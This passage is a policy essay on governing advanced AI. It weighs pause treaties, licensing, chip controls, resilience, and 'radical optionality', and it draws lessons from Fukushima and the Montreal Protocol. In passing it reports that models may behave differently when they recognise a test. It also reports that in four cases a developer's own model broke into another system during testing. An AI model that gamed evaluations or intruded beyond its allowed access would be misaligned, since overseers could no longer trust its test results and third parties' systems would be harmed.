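Some people want to halt the most advanced AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories argued that developers were racing to build systems that nobody, including the developers, could understand, predict or reliably control. No leading laboratory paused. A second statement, in 2025, asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

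Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have gone further and drafted a treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs, track the specialized chips that large runs need, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Countries could adopt the treaty in stages, starting with locating the chips. The case for stopping in advance is that nobody could correct the mistake after losing control of a superintelligent system.

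The ban on research is the most intrusive part, but limits on computing power would not work for long without it. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at a hundredth of the computing power needed to train a dangerous model today. If better methods cut that requirement by two-thirds each year, someone could train the model under the cap after a little over four years. To keep the limit effective, a government must either keep lowering it, which would affect more and more ordinary users, or restrict what scientists may study and publish.

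A halt would also delay better AI, which, as Bostrom emphasizes, might have saved lives in the meantime. Its supporters must therefore show that people could use the time well, for example by learning how to control such systems. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, add that restricting AI in democracies may not make a catastrophe less likely if authoritarian states continue. This is a strong objection to a halt by one country, but a weaker one to a treaty that includes China. They also say that neither the United States nor Europe has any realistic chance of adopting such a treaty soon, which is probably true but doesn't show that the treaty would be a bad idea.

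Licensing is a less drastic measure. A government agency would have to approve each of the most capable models before release, as medicines regulators approve drugs. Licensing depends on tests that can tell dangerous models from safe ones. If models behave differently when they recognize a test, the agency could approve dangerous models or, to avoid that, refuse nearly all models.

Nonproliferation measures include export controls on chips and restrictions on publishing model weights. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such measures can delay the spread of AI capabilities by only a few months. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has been expensive, but it was possible because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are well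 known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

Supporters of the treaty would answer that advanced chips are the bottleneck. Chips do limit training, which takes enormous numbers of them in large data centers. But running a finished model takes far fewer, so chip controls can delay the next model but do little about one that people have already copied. Anyone who thinks this kind of control will eventually be necessary therefore has a reason to start early, before developers publish the models it is meant to control.

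### Making society harder to harm

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity of a society or system to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Resilience to cyberattacks means paying people to report flaws, using AI to find weaknesses in hospitals and power grids, and fixing what is found. Resilience to biological attacks means checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures also work against human attackers, so money spent on them isn't wasted if AI turns out to be less dangerous than people fear.

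They cite the history of computer security. Tools that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone can download them, including attackers, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. The change was still painful, and around 2000, teenagers could bring down some of the world's largest websites.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks after September, as attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or access to other models that had been resold illegally. According to CyberScoop, the centre said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. But many schools, hospitals and small agencies do not follow such practice, and some could not afford to.

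The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will change the labor market slowly, but not about safety. He thinks AI is abnormal because dangerous abilities can appear that even its developers did not expect. In his view this calls for extraordinary regulation, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that he doesn't say what such regulation would look like. They describe three features that make an intervention more extraordinary:

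- It restricts an activity because of expected harm, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency order.

They treat these three features as matters of degree. The more of them an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. An executive order that banned the publication of model weights tomorrow would have all three. A law requiring companies to test models before release would have the first and perhaps the second, but not the third, because a legislature would have debated it.

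The second feature fits misuse much better than it fits the incidents of 2026. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer can say that someone else did the harm. In each of Anthropic's four cases, a company's own model broke into someone else's system during testing, with no criminal involved. Rules about how companies run such tests restrict those directly responsible, so they need less justification by Kapoor and Narayanan's own standard.

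Resilience also has limits that they mostly don't discuss. It works only if defenders can keep up and society survives the first serious attack well enough to learn from it. Those assumptions are reasonable for computer worms but much less safe for an AI system that is better than every defender, which is the case advocates of a halt have in mind.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is hard to organize. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, but protecting thousands of hospitals takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they think the US government is bad at all of this. They still want governments to get better at it because limits on access could fail as soon as someone finds a cheaper way to train models.

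### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, propose a policy that they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build up their ability to regulate well later. The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that people will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, within ten years.
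2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such large civilian and military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight will take years.

A preview draft by Winter and Bullock included a fifth assumption, later dropped, that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks. Leaving it out makes the argument acceptable to more people, since someone who expects disaster also has a reason to want competent regulators. But the published essay still relies on something similar when it argues against stricter rules, because it cites the fact that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run.

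The fourth assumption matters most for timing. Suppose a testing agency takes three years to build, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that AI becomes dangerous enough to need it. If the government starts now, the agency has a 14 percent chance of coming too late. If it waits two years for better evidence, the chance rises to 23 percent. Waiting makes sense only if what the government learns in those two years is worth the added risk.

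The measures are mostly modest. They include reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, secure channels between governments, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and better security for model weights. Bullock (2026) adds that governments need to hire better technical staff, and notes that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times as much funding as its American counterpart.

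The word "radical" refers to how much Winter and Bullock would spend. They argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted would still pay for itself a thousand times over if it had a 5 percent chance of some positive effect. Whether that is true depends on how large the effect is. If a program costs $1 billion and has a 5 percent chance of helping, it has to produce more than $20 billion in benefits when it helps to justify its cost. Many AI policies might meet that test. Political support is also scarcer than money, and a government that uses it on one measure may have little left for another.

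A 1992 law on home audio recording shows what can go wrong when governments regulate too early. Personal computers made it mostly obsolete soon after Congress passed it. Governments can instead gain new powers and wait to regulate, but those powers can still be abused. Bullock admits that libertarians may see optionality as giving the government a hammer and hoping it won't go looking for nails. One reader of his article raised a related problem, citing a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that FTC commissioners serve at the president's pleasure. An agency whose leaders can be dismissed at any time may struggle to keep expert staff, however much money it has.

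Another reader pointed out that governments would still have to decide when to use their new powers. A government can avoid that decision by continuing to prepare.

### One costly precaution and one wise one

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies burned more fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that people used less heating as a result, and that at least 1,280 more people died in cold weather in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. In 2012, John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson had estimated that radiation from the accident would eventually kill about 130 people, with a range of 15 to 1,100.

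Both figures come from models, and the comparison doesn't show that Japan should have kept every reactor running. Nobody had checked whether the other reactors could withstand a similar tsunami, and a second accident might have been worse. But the government could have tried to restart the safest plants sooner, or helped people pay for heating. The shutdown was meant to be temporary but lasted for years, and no reactor restarted under the new safety rules until August 2015. Anyone who proposes a pause in AI should therefore say in advance what would end it.

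Governments did much better at protecting the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half, before scientists had firmly established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. As the evidence grew stronger, they tightened the treaty to phase out CFCs.

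A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the treaty would cost $235 billion worldwide up to 2060 and bring $459 billion in benefits to fishing, farming and materials, not counting health benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

Governments weren't fully certain of the danger when they acted to protect the ozone layer, but chemists could explain how CFCs destroy ozone, and other researchers could look for the damage that the theory predicted. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and they were able to develop substitutes. Few companies can build the most capable AI models, too, but there is no agreed theory of how AI would cause a catastrophe, and nobody has a substitute that offers the same benefits without the possible danger. The Montreal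 Protocol's timing is the easiest part to copy. Governments began with a moderate measure, kept collecting evidence, and agreed in advance on how to strengthen the rules.

### Steps that help in most futures

Sarma and colleagues give similar advice in a RAND report. They separate policies that help whenever advanced AI arrives from those that make sense only if it arrives on a certain timetable. They advise governments to start on the first group now, including building technical expertise, the ability to test models, and ways to track what AI can do. For the second group, governments should say openly which timetable they are assuming and when they will review it.

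They also think different policies should respond to different events. Security measures should respond to what a model can do, even if nobody is selling it yet, because a model that can help design a dangerous virus is a problem as soon as it exists. Help for workers can wait for actual job losses, but governments need to set up the benefits and training programs beforehand, because that too takes years. Sarma and colleagues admit that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of these preparations won't be ready in time.

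The table compares the main measures on this basis.

| Measure | If AI advances quickly | If AI advances slowly | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Give early warning | Still reveal ordinary failures at low cost | Officials who read the reports and can act |
| Public bodies that test models | Very useful if they already exist | Waste some money | Models that behave in tests as they do in use |
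| Better computer and biological security | Helps, but may not be enough | Helps against human attackers | Defenders who can keep up |
| Licensing the most capable models | Could stop a dangerous release | Delays useful products and favors large companies | Reliable tests |
| Limits on chips and published weights | Gain months, perhaps longer | Restrict research while rivals catch up | Few places able to build powerful AI |
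| An international halt | Could prevent the worst outcome | Gives up large benefits | Compliance by all leading countries, and good use of the time |

The first three measures are worth starting now, even for someone who thinks the danger is small. They cost relatively little, governments can scale them back, and two of them help with problems people already have. The other three cost much more, so justifying them requires either a higher probability of catastrophe or better evidence that they would work.

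But a measure can be justified in every future and still be too weak in the worst one. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that superintelligent AI will kill everyone within ten years would be foolish to settle for incident reports. The table can't show that this person is wrong, but it can show that they should want the first three measures as well, because a treaty would need inspectors, tests and reliable information about what companies are building.

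Governments could also prepare for the costlier measures by agreeing on which developments would make them reconsider those measures. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or that automate more than half of AI research. They warn against making the response automatic, because nobody can foresee the circumstances. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically.

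A trigger could instead force a decision without fixing its outcome. Once independent testers confirm one of these milestones, a law might require the government to announce within 60 days whether it will require licenses, and to publish its reasons. Officials could still decide to do nothing, but they could no longer put off the decision by waiting to see how everyone else reacts, as the students in the smoky room did.
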